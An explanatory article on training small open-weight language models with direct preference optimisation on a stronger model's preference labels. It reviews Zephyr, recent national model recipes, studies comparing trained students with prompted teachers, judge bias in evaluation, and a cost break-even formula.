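# Training small open models on a stronger model's preferences with direct preference optimisation

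## What distilling preferences means

Preference distillation means training a small language model on a stronger model's judgements of which answers are better. The stronger model, the teacher, compares or scores several answers to the same prompt. A developer then trains the smaller model, the student, to be more likely to produce answers like those the teacher rated highly and less likely to produce the others. The student is normally an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The usual training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed DPO for human labels (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023), and other developers soon applied it to labels from models.

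### Basic terms

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines a large language model as a neural network that learns from big text collections to generate text by predicting what comes next. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, then adds one token to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which preference training raises or lowers. Pre-training, the first round of learning, produces a base model that continues text fluently but has had little practice in answering requests. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards.

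Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. These examples don't show the model what to avoid, or which of two acceptable answers a user would prefer. Preference pairs provide that information. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to compare answers than to supply expert ones.

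When people label the pairs, their labels are called human feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for using it in 2022. Labellers ranked answers, a separate network (the reward model) learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. Türkoğlu recounts that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter result to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. There were about 40 labellers, most of them English-speaking, so the model learned the preferences of a small group. With AI feedback, a model labels the pairs instead, so the student learns the preferences of a single teacher, including its mistakes.

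In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model handles the new case the same way, with no change to its weights. GPT-3's developers typically used 10 to 100 examples, which raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a question-answering test, from 64.3% to 71.2%. Few-shot prompting is the obvious alternative to training a student, since a developer who can query a teacher for labels can usually also prompt it to do the task.

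Developers often report the outcome of preference training as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. AlpacaEval, a common test, has 805 prompts, and originally GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so a student can raise its win rate just by writing more. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses a statistical adjustment to estimate the win rate if both models' answers were equally long.

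### Writing, judging and evaluating

A strong model can write answers, judge answers for training, or evaluate the finished student. The literature does not always distinguish these roles, and the term "preference distillation" has two meanings.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) uses "distilling preferences" for pairs whose chosen answer the teacher wrote. The teacher's answer passes a check, another procedure supplies the rejected answer, and the source of each answer determines its label, so the teacher never compares them. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase for the teacher's verdicts and, where the teacher supplied one, its own answer. The difference matters because a student partly imitates the teacher's text when it learns from teacher-written answers, but may never see any of that text when it learns from verdicts on other models' answers.

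*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* describes experiments that used Direct Nash Optimization, a relative of DPO, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With GPT-4o as annotator, the student gained 13.6 points of length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o's answers. With the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B as annotator, it gained 8.4 points, or 62% as much. When the comparison answers came from an older GPT-4, the gain with the Llama annotator was only 45% of the gain with GPT-4o as annotator. The training data also contained a reference answer for the student to learn from, and nobody had recorded where that answer came from in these runs, so it is unknown how much of the 62% came from the annotator's verdicts and how much from copied text. The researchers therefore claim only that an open-weight model can do the rating.

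If the model that labelled the training pairs also grades the student, a high grade confirms that the student has learned what this model rewards. That was the aim of the training, but it is weak evidence that people would agree with the grade. Models used as judges also tend to favour text written by themselves or by similar models, which is called self-preference. This can inflate the scores of a student trained on data from a model related to the judge, an effect called preference leakage.

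Self-preference can also distort the training labels if the judge has to choose between its own answer and another model's. *Thomson* (2026), a project on nationally controlled AI, guards against this by excluding every model in the judge's family from the pool that writes the candidate answers.

### From written principles to DPO

AI feedback predates DPO. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a list of principles written by people, and its choices replace human labels. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) groups it with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a name already in use by 2023, and attributes its advantage to scale, since a developer can run many annotating models in parallel with no human bottleneck. Like InstructGPT, Constitutional AI still requires training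 a reward model and running a reinforcement learning stage.

In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers sampled during training. It keeps a frozen copy of the student, the reference model, and measures how far training has raised the probability of each answer relative to that copy. The loss is lower when the probability rises more for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. In a summarisation test with GPT-4 as judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, about 57%. The largest model in the experiments had six billion parameters. The paper describes human labels, but the loss does not depend on who did the labelling, so GPT-4's preferences can be used in the same way.

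Good open models took time to follow. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce human-feedback pipelines in the open, and that finding the right data and settings for DPO took until about the autumn. Zephyr, which Lambert co-authored, was one of the models that changed this.

### Zephyr

Zephyr (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) is the first well-known run of the whole procedure. It started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest base model of its size, and used no human annotation.

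For SFT, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. The student model first trained on the full set picked up bad habits from the text. It capitalised words wrongly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unwanted answers and kept about 200,000 conversations.

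The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of 64,000 prompts, each with four model answers rated by GPT-4. The team used the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen one. They picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, instead of taking the worst, because they wanted more variety and a harder task for the student.

Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. That figure excludes generating GPT-4's ratings, which the team got ready-made. The final model had one pass (epoch) of SFT and three of DPO.

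On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained on a lot of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr's plain win rate was 90.60%, against 92.66% for Llama 2 Chat and 95.28% for GPT-4. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. The team trained it only for helpfulness, not safety. When asked for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

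These scores are now out of date. The AlpacaEval opponent was already an old model in 2023, the win rate is not corrected for length, and GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and graded the results. Tunstall and colleagues name this last problem as their main limitation, since GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and answers that are long but possibly wrong.

The comparison of training steps has aged better, because every variant faced the same judge. Each step below lasted one epoch.

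| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.07% |

DPO without SFT failed badly. The model had not learned the format of a conversation and went on printing turn markers after its answer.

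The models in the two bottom rows were both trained with GPT-4's ratings of the same collection of answers. Copying the top-rated answers lowered both scores, while training on pairs raised the MT-Bench score, so the rejected answers seem to have carried useful information. On AlpacaEval, the gain from DPO is 0.42 percentage points and each figure has a stated uncertainty of about 1.2, so the table hardly supports Tunstall and colleagues' description of the gain as large on both tests. The final model is better evidence. After three epochs of DPO, it scored about five points above the SFT model on AlpacaEval and 0.7 above it on MT-Bench. By then it had fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, and the team was surprised that this did no harm.

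### Who labels the data now

DPO has since dropped out of most leading recipes. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, which covers models up to June 2026, Timbers and Lambert date the change to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek R1, whose developers made reinforcement learning central to its training. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, then teach one general student to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the student generates. Developers also call this distillation, though it involves no preference pairs. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly fixes small flaws left by SFT on other models' text, and that it will still work for teams that are starting a recipe with little in place and want easy gains.

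Smaller and national projects fit that description, and many still use DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model family, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier open-weight models trained with DPO. The Jais developers built more than 200,000 preference pairs of their own, starting from public collections.

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, came between Zephyr and the current recipes. According to the slides *from research to practice*, a pool of 22 models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them. Ai2 changed this arrangement for *Olmo 3* (2025). More recent accounts include *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), for Hebrew; the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026); *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026); and *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), on a Japanese model family from October 2026.

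| Report | Who wrote the compared answers | What decided chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, Instruct models | Stronger and weaker models | The writer's size for some pairs, a GPT judge for others |
| *Dicta-LM 3.0*, some pairs | The developers' own model, with a temporary instruction about the answer's language | The way the developers built the pair |
| *Index SLM Technical Report*, writing tasks | Sampled model answers | A reward model trained in-house |
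| *Thomson*, one part of the data | Several open-weight models, sometimes the student | A judge from outside the writers' model families |
| Cheng and colleagues | The student after SFT | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Liu and colleagues | The student after SFT | gpt-oss-120b |

None of the methods in these rows has a person mark each pair. The bigger change since Zephyr is who writes the answers. Zephyr's pairs came entirely from other models (off-policy answers), whereas several of the 2026 teams sample answers from the student they are training (on-policy answers). The Index SLM developers did this for safety data after trying human-written refusals as chosen answers. Their model gave such text a low probability, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Refusals the model wrote itself under a special instruction did not have these effects.

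LLM-jp-4 has the most fully documented pipeline of this kind. It comes in two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and was post-trained with SFT and DPO, without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled four answers from the SFT model. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and a smaller safety set from 1 to 5. The team used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. For safety pairs, the best answer had to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

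The same gpt-oss-120b had already written the reasoning and most of the final answers in the SFT data. It had also filtered them, keeping only samples to which it gave full marks on all five criteria. The student first learned to write like gpt-oss-120b, which then picked the best of the student's attempts. If gpt-oss-120b favours writing like its own, that bias could affect which attempts it picked.

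The effect of DPO varies a good deal between projects. In *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 21.8% after SFT to 43.3%, and its score on a mathematics test from 65.1 to 79.6. Its score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, barely changed (81.7 to 82.0). The 32-billion-parameter version gained even more on AlpacaEval but lost about three points on safety. For CantoneseLLM v2, DPO took only 14 GPU-hours at the 8-billion size. It fixed a fault where the model left its reasoning section empty, but recovered only part of the benchmark performance lost in SFT. The later reinforcement learning stage recovered more but took 441 GPU-hours.

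Licences also limit the choice of teacher. Liu and colleagues build training data only with models under open-source licences, which excludes OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, Anthropic's restrict training competing models without approval, and recent Llama licences impose naming rules on models trained with Llama's outputs. The team also checks which models helped to make each public dataset and applies the same test to them, whatever the dataset's own licence. Zephyr's preference data would fail this test because it includes ratings from GPT-4.

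## Deciding between a trained small model and a prompted teacher

A developer who wants a strong model's behaviour can prompt that model for every request, or train a smaller model once and run that instead. The usual reason for training is lower cost. Several papers also report that a small model trained with DPO matches or beats a much larger prompted model. The evidence is mixed, and much of it depends on how well the researchers prompted the larger model.

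A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the request. Adding worked examples or a rubric (the grading criteria) often makes the teacher harder to beat, so a student's win over a zero-shot teacher is weak evidence that it would beat a well-prompted one. Direct comparisons with a teacher given worked examples are rare. Of six relevant studies from 2024 to 2026, only one clearly reports such a teacher's results on the same test as the trained student's.

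Three of the six papers concern tutoring. In *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization*, Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to ask questions that help a novice programmer find a bug. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to tutor pupils in maths. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to pupils' mistakes.

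The other three papers studied different tasks. Li and Zhou (2026) worked on search queries in *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*. Ravi, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Small But Funny*, trained the small model BART-large to rewrite plain sentences as jokes. The Llama experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* covered general requests.

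| Study | Larger model and its prompt | What decided chosen and rejected | Judge | Student against larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | DeepSeek-V3.1, zero-shot and with four examples | Search results | Search results | 0.654 to 0.705 on one of four test sets |
| Ashok Kumar and Lan | GPT-4, with and without step-by-step reasoning | Who wrote the question: a person or GPT-4 | Similarity to human questions | 18.3 to 17.6 on one measure, 42.0 to 45.2 on another |
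| Scarlatos and colleagues | GPT-4o, with the rubric | GPT-4o's rubric score and a model predicting pupils' success | The same two models | 9.37 to 9.40 on the rubric, 0.65 to 0.49 on predicted success |
| Petukhova and colleagues | GPT-5, as a tutor | GPT-5 wrote the chosen answer, GPT-4.1 a worse version | Ten people | Preferred in 54.3% of 35 dialogues |
| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | GPT-4o, answering each prompt directly | GPT-4o's ratings | GPT-4o | 45.3% length-controlled win rate |
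| Ravi and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | Llama 2 70B's choices | GPT-4 | Won or tied 52% |

### The comparison with a few-shot teacher

A search engine that matches words can miss a document that uses different words from the query. Query expansion reduces this problem by having a language model write a short passage answering the query and then searching with both the query and the passage.

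Li and Zhou used DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters, as the teacher. For each of 8,000 English and 1,312 Chinese training queries, the teacher wrote one passage from a zero-shot prompt and another from a prompt with four examples. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first learned to reproduce both kinds of passage from a zero-shot prompt.

The teacher wrote both passages in each preference pair but did not judge them. Li and Zhou ran a search with each passage and scored the results by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The higher-scoring passage became the chosen answer if the scores differed by at least 0.01.

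| Test set | Queries | Teacher, zero-shot | Teacher, few-shot | Untrained 4B model, few-shot | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL19 | 43 | 0.674 | 0.705 | 0.624 | 0.654 |
| TREC DL20 | 54 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.580 | 0.592 |
| TREC DL21 | 53 | 0.582 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| MIRACL-zh (Chinese) | 393 | 0.378 | 0.384 | 0.323 | 0.337 |

On every test set, the student scores below the teacher with its better prompt, whether zero-shot or few-shot. Li and Zhou's headline figure of about 97% of the teacher's performance compares the student with the zero-shot teacher on DL19. Against the few-shot teacher, the figure is 93% on the same queries and 88% on the Chinese set. The student beats the few-shot teacher only on DL21, where the examples made the teacher worse. Those examples came from an earlier paper and were in English even for Chinese queries, so a developer who chose examples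 for the task might get better results from the teacher.

Li and Zhou repeated the DL19 experiment with a smaller teacher, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1. The student scored 0.660 against 0.652 for the few-shot teacher. It was very slightly behind on a second ranking measure and clearly behind on a third, which measures how high the first relevant document appears (0.832 to 0.860). With 43 queries, a lead of 0.008 on one measure could easily be chance. Li and Zhou suggest that the student did well because DPO trained it on the search score itself, but they do not conclude that it surpassed its teacher in general.

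The case for training is stronger when the alternative is prompting the same small model. The trained student scored higher than the untrained 4B model with a few-shot prompt on all four sets, and the difference was statistically significant on two. It also took 0.10 seconds per query instead of 0.42, because it did not have to process the examples each time. OLMo took 2.3 seconds on the same hardware and needed 64 GB of GPU memory, compared with 9 GB for the student. DeepSeek took 4.7 seconds through its API, including network and server delays.

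### Three tutoring students

Ashok Kumar and Lan report that their student does better than GPT-4, or about as well. The chosen answers in its training data were written by people, who gave several suitable questions for each point in a debugging conversation, so the student was learning human preferences. GPT-4 wrote only the rejected answers, using a few-shot prompt that asked for questions that were irrelevant, repeated, too direct or premature. A GPT-4 check then removed 28% of these, nearly all because they were acceptable questions.

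The scores measure similarity to the human questions. ROUGE-L measures overlap of words in the same order, and BERTScore compares meaning. With five sampled questions per turn, the student scored higher than GPT-4 on ROUGE-L (18.3 against 17.6) but lower on BERTScore (42.0 against 45.2). The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study by the dataset's creators.

Neither measure seems to track quality well. GPT-3.5 had a higher BERTScore, 48.9, than GPT-4 or the student. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored worst on both measures, because it wrote many questions and lost marks for each one that didn't match a human-written one. Yet when the dataset's creators read the outputs, they judged the step-by-step ones best. The student also had an advantage because it was trained on human questions from the same dataset. Its lead of 0.7 points on 16 test dialogues does not show that it asks better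 questions than GPT-4, and Ashok Kumar and Lan left a systematic human evaluation to future work.

Scarlatos and colleagues gave the larger model, GPT-4o, a better prompt. They included their six-part rubric, which covers accuracy, progress, identifying the error, hinting, withholding the answer and encouragement. They also instructed the model to aim for a correct reply from the pupil.

The tutor replies in the training data came from people, GPT-4o and two small Llama models. Each reply's score gave equal weight to GPT-4o's overall rating on the rubric and the output of LLMKT, a separate model that predicts whether the pupil's next answer will be correct. The student model first learned to reproduce GPT-4o's replies, then trained with DPO on 9,662 pairs.

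The student and GPT-4o scored almost the same on the rubric, at 9.37 and 9.40 out of 10, with GPT-4o as judge. The student scored much higher on success as predicted by LLMKT, at 0.65 to GPT-4o's 0.49. But LLMKT's prediction was also half of the training signal, so the student, unlike GPT-4o, had been trained to raise this score.

A model can raise the predicted chance of a correct reply simply by asking an easier question. In one dialogue about the profit on strawberries, GPT-4o worked out part of the problem and asked for the total profit, while the student model asked the pupil to divide $50 by 2. LLMKT predicted a correct reply with probability 0.59 for GPT-4o's question and 0.84 for the student model's. Small steps can be good teaching, but a correct answer to an easier question does not show that a pupil has learned more. In addition, GPT-3.5 simulated the pupils in this dataset.

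Two volunteers then rated 50 replies from each tutor, taken from ten dialogues. The student averaged 8.55 and GPT-4o 8.07. The difference was statistically significant, but it is only weak evidence for the student because the volunteers hardly agreed (their scores had a correlation of 0.15) and five consecutive replies from one dialogue are not independent. An earlier student from some of the same researchers, which wrote feedback on maths answers, did not match GPT-4.

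Petukhova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from human judges. GPT-5 wrote the chosen reply in each training pair, and GPT-4.1 rewrote it to be worse in some respect, for example by giving away the final answer or missing the pupil's mistake. Ten annotators, all students or professors, then compared the trained tutor with GPT-5 on 35 dialogues and preferred the trained tutor in 54.3% of them. With so few dialogues, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 38% to 71%, so either model could be better. Annotators could also declare a tie, so GPT-5 did not necessarily win the remaining 45.7%.

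The student and GPT-5 may not have had the same information. The student's input included the correct solution and a flag showing whether the pupil was right. Petukhova and colleagues don't say, where they list GPT-5 as a baseline, whether its input included these too. If it didn't, some of the student's success could come from the extra information.

The choice of judge changed the result. GPT-5 ranked its own replies above the student's in most of the same comparisons. LoMTL, a small model trained to grade tutoring, more often favoured the student. LoMTL also agreed somewhat better with the human annotators, with a kappa of 0.52 against GPT-5's 0.44. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

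The student's main weakness was accuracy. GPT-5 checked 1,000 replies from each model for factual errors and passed 96.2% of its own and 60.1% of the student's. The student often copied a wrong number from the problem or from the pupil's work. To correct this, the team automatically created 20,000 more preference pairs by changing the numbers in good replies, and ran DPO again. The pass rate rose to 70.1%, but it was only 57.0% when the pupil had made a mistake, which is when a tutor matters most. GPT-5's pass rate in those cases was 97.5%.

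GPT-5 may have graded its own replies too leniently, but probably not enough to explain a 26-point gap. The annotators preferred this improved version of the student, although GPT-5 still found a factual error in about three out of ten of its replies. Their most common complaints about GPT-5 were that it revealed the final answer and left the pupil too little to work out. A prompt that forbids this might fix much of the problem, since GPT-5 wrote the good examples that the student learned from.

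DPO did not reliably improve accuracy either. When the student's input had the flag but not the solution, DPO lowered the pass rate from 55.6% to 39.2%. For GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model that the team also trained, the pass rate fell from 84.4% to 66.7%.

### When the teacher is also the judge

In the main run of *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated the candidates, supplied the opposing answers in the test and judged the result. Three rounds of training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama student's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Without the correction for length, the student won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, which is indistinguishable from an even contest in a test of that size. The student did not overtake its teacher, even though the judge may have favoured the student.

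The trained student did score higher than a larger Llama model. Without further training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a length-controlled win rate of 41.4% against GPT-4o. When this 70B model replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the student still scored higher than it on three of four measures and was 1.3 points behind on the fourth. GPT-4o judged both Llama models, and they were never compared directly with each other.

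The Llama student kept 62% of its gain after this change of annotator. A Mistral 7B student kept 82% when Mistral Large replaced GPT-4o, gaining 9.5 points instead of 11.7. That student's answers also grew from an average of about 1,400 characters to 7,700. The length correction may not work well for answers this long, which makes the 82% less certain.

The researchers also removed parts of the procedure one at a time, using a separate set of runs in which the full procedure scored 43.9% against GPT-4o.

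| Change to the procedure | Change in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No GPT-4o reference answers | −6.9 points |
| GPT-4o's answer always marked as the better one | −8.7 points |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | −5.9 points |
| No pairs carried over from earlier rounds | −8.9 points |

Two other settings mattered little. Changing the number of sampled answers per prompt from one to seven moved the win rate by at most 2.1 points, and changing the minimum rating gap from one to five moved it by at most 2.4. The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences may be noise.

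The first row is the most relevant to whether verdicts alone are enough. Without the reference answers, the student gained 5.3 points over the untrained model, compared with 12.2 for the full procedure, so more than half of the gain depended on having GPT-4o's own text among the candidates.

Ravi and colleagues measured the results of imitation and DPO separately. Their student first imitated jokes that Llama 2 70B had written from a zero-shot prompt. It then wrote its own jokes, and the teacher chose the better of two for DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the student won or tied against the teacher 30% of the time after imitation and 52% after DPO. Because the 52% includes ties, the student may still have lost more often than it won.

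With the teacher as judge, the figures were 28% for the imitating student and 60% for the student trained on the teacher's verdicts. The first figure is slightly lower than with GPT-4 as judge, and the second is eight points higher. Some of the improvement was therefore probably in qualities that the teacher favours, a problem related to preference leakage. On sentences from a different dataset, the figure for the student trained on verdicts was 47%, again with the teacher as judge.

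### Why a student might surpass its teacher

A model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, just as a person can often tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either. If so, its judgements would contain knowledge that its answers lack. The humour experiment is consistent with this idea. Llama 2 70B agreed with human annotators about which joke was funnier in 76% of pairs, and training on its judgements improved the student well beyond what imitation had achieved.

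A model may, however, have the same blind spots as a judge that it has as a writer. GPT-5's tutoring replies often revealed the whole solution, leaving the pupil with nothing to do. When Petukhova and colleagues had it grade its own factually correct replies, it marked 76% as fully "actionable", meaning that they gave the pupil a useful next step. LoMTL marked only 20% that way. GPT-5 overlooked its own mistake when judging, so training a small model on such verdicts would not discourage that mistake. The humour judge also changed its choice in 15% of pairs when the jokes swapped places, and in 20% it picked the longer joke although people preferred the shorter.

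Choosing the best of several sampled answers could also help. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical answer. If training could teach the student to produce that quality every time, the student might overtake a teacher that gives only one answer per request. An unreliable judge reduces the benefit. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the answer it picks is only about half a standard deviation better than average.

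Experiments provide little support for a large effect of this kind. The number of samples made almost no difference in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. A developer can also ask a prompted teacher for four answers and keep the best, but this costs four times as much on every request, whereas the student's developer pays for the selection only once.

Training can also use far more examples than a typical few-shot prompt. Li and Zhou put four examples in the prompt and trained on thousands of queries. Training worked better than prompting for the 4B model. But the 685-billion-parameter teacher, prompted with the same four examples, beat the trained student on three of the four test sets, even though the student had trained on far more examples.

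The most convincing reason to train a small model is a second signal that does not come from the teacher. Search results showed which of DeepSeek's passages worked, and this information was not available when DeepSeek wrote them. The results of Scarlatos and colleagues follow the same pattern. GPT-4o had the rubric in its prompt, and the student only matched it on the rubric. The student clearly outperformed GPT-4o on LLMKT's prediction, which GPT-4o was never given.

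Even then, the right comparison may be with a teacher that also has access to the signal. A developer could use LLMKT to choose among several GPT-4o replies, or pick few-shot examples that scored well. Neither team reports trying this. Where the teacher's judgments are the only signal, the results so far suggest that the student will approach the teacher on a narrow task, and that any claim that it does better needs testing.

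### When training pays for itself

If the student is good enough, the decision becomes a matter of volume. Training pays for itself after this number of calls:

**break-even calls = (labelling cost + training cost) ÷ (teacher's cost per call − student's cost per call)**

The GPT-4o run in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives realistic quantities for the upfront work of training. It used about 64,000 prompts and 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote reference answers in roughly half of those calls and rated six answers at once in the other half. Generating the student's answers and training the student took 27 to 36 hours on four A100 GPUs, or up to 144 GPU-hours.

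This estimate assumes that the teacher costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that a GPU costs $2 an hour. These are round figures, because rates differ between providers and change often. A reference answer might take 150 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and a rating call might take 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Labelling then costs about $760 and GPU time about $290, for a total of about $1,050.

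A few-shot call to the teacher with 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens would cost $0.00675. A zero-shot call with 150 input tokens would cost about half as much. If the student costs $0.0001 per call on a shared server, the results are as follows.

| Alternative to the student | Cost of creating the student | Saving per call | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot teacher | $1,050 | $0.0067 | 160,000 calls |
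| Zero-shot teacher | $1,050 | $0.0033 | 320,000 calls |
| Few-shot teacher, with $5,000 of staff time for training | $6,050 | $0.0067 | 910,000 calls |
| Few-shot prompt on a model at a tenth of the teacher's price, with the same staff time | $6,050 | $0.0006 | 10.5 million calls |

Staff time matters more than labels or computing, especially for a narrow task such as query expansion, where 16,000 short teacher calls would cost less than $50 at these prices and one GPU is enough for training. The real alternative to a trained student may be a cheap model with a good prompt, as in the last row, rather than the teacher. If that model can do the work, training a student is worthwhile only for a very large number of requests.

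If the developer has to rent a GPU for the student full time at $2 an hour, it costs about $1,460 a month, as much as 216,000 few-shot calls to the teacher. Below that monthly volume, using the student saves no money, so the developer never recovers the cost of training.

Errors can matter more than any of these prices. In the factuality test by Petukhova and colleagues, the student made about 26 more errors per 100 replies than GPT-5. If each error costs the developer one cent, the extra errors add $0.0026 to the average cost of a call and remove about 40% of the saving over a few-shot teacher. At three cents per error, they cost more than the student saves, so it never breaks even.

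The formula leaves out some benefits of a small model. It can answer faster and run on the developer's own machines, which keeps private data away from an outside company. Scarlatos and colleagues give pupils' privacy as one reason for wanting an open tutor. A developer who needs speed or privacy may reasonably choose the small model even if it costs more.

### The end of OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning

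Until recently there was an intermediate option. A developer could upload preference pairs to OpenAI, which would run DPO on one of its own smaller models, with no need for the developer to manage GPUs. Petukhova and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 nano in this way. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages, according to its deprecation timeline:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start.
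- From 2 July 2026, organisations also lost access if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027. Microsoft offered more time to customers who had begun fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini on its Foundry platform by 31 March 2026. It planned to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running there until 31 March 2027.

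New projects can therefore no longer use OpenAI's service, which strengthens the case for an open-weight student. The developer has the weights and can keep running the model whatever happens to the teacher.

OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o a month later, so developers whose applications prompt either model will have to switch to another and retest their prompts. A student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts will still work, but its developer won't be able to get new verdicts from GPT-4o through the standard API. Anyone who may want to retrain a student or check its labels later should save the teacher's prompts, answers and scores while the teacher is available.

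## Deciding between preference labels and copied answers

A teacher that can compare two answers can usually also write one, so a developer could skip the preference pairs and use SFT alone to train the student on the teacher's answers. When the student still writes much worse than its teacher, this often works at least as well as training on the teacher's preferences. DPO helps most once copying no longer improves the student, and it can fail if the student gives the chosen answers a very low probability.

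### GPT-4's answers against GPT-4's verdicts

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared the two uses of a teacher on the same prompts. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways:

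- **Copying:** The student trained by SFT on a stronger model's answers to all the prompts.
- **Feedback:** The student trained by SFT on answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other prompts, a judge chose between an answer from the model that wrote the SFT data and an answer from the student. The student then trained on these pairs with DPO.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude wrote answers, and GPT-4 and Claude served as judges. The students were tested on AlpacaEval, where the model that had labelled the training pairs also graded the students, using the same instructions. That should favour feedback, because the test measures the same preferences the student trains on. Using only 10% of the prompts for SFT was not much of a handicap either, since Llama 7B's win rate barely rose when the team trained it on all of them.

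After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, GPT-4's feedback could raise the win rate by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, without feedback, matched or beat the feedback procedure for every base model. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4. For Mistral 7B, DPO on GPT-4's labels added 14.4 points to the SFT model's win rate, while copying GPT-4's answers added about 20. Reinforcement learning on the same labels added at most 3.4 points, although a limited computing budget may have reduced the gain.

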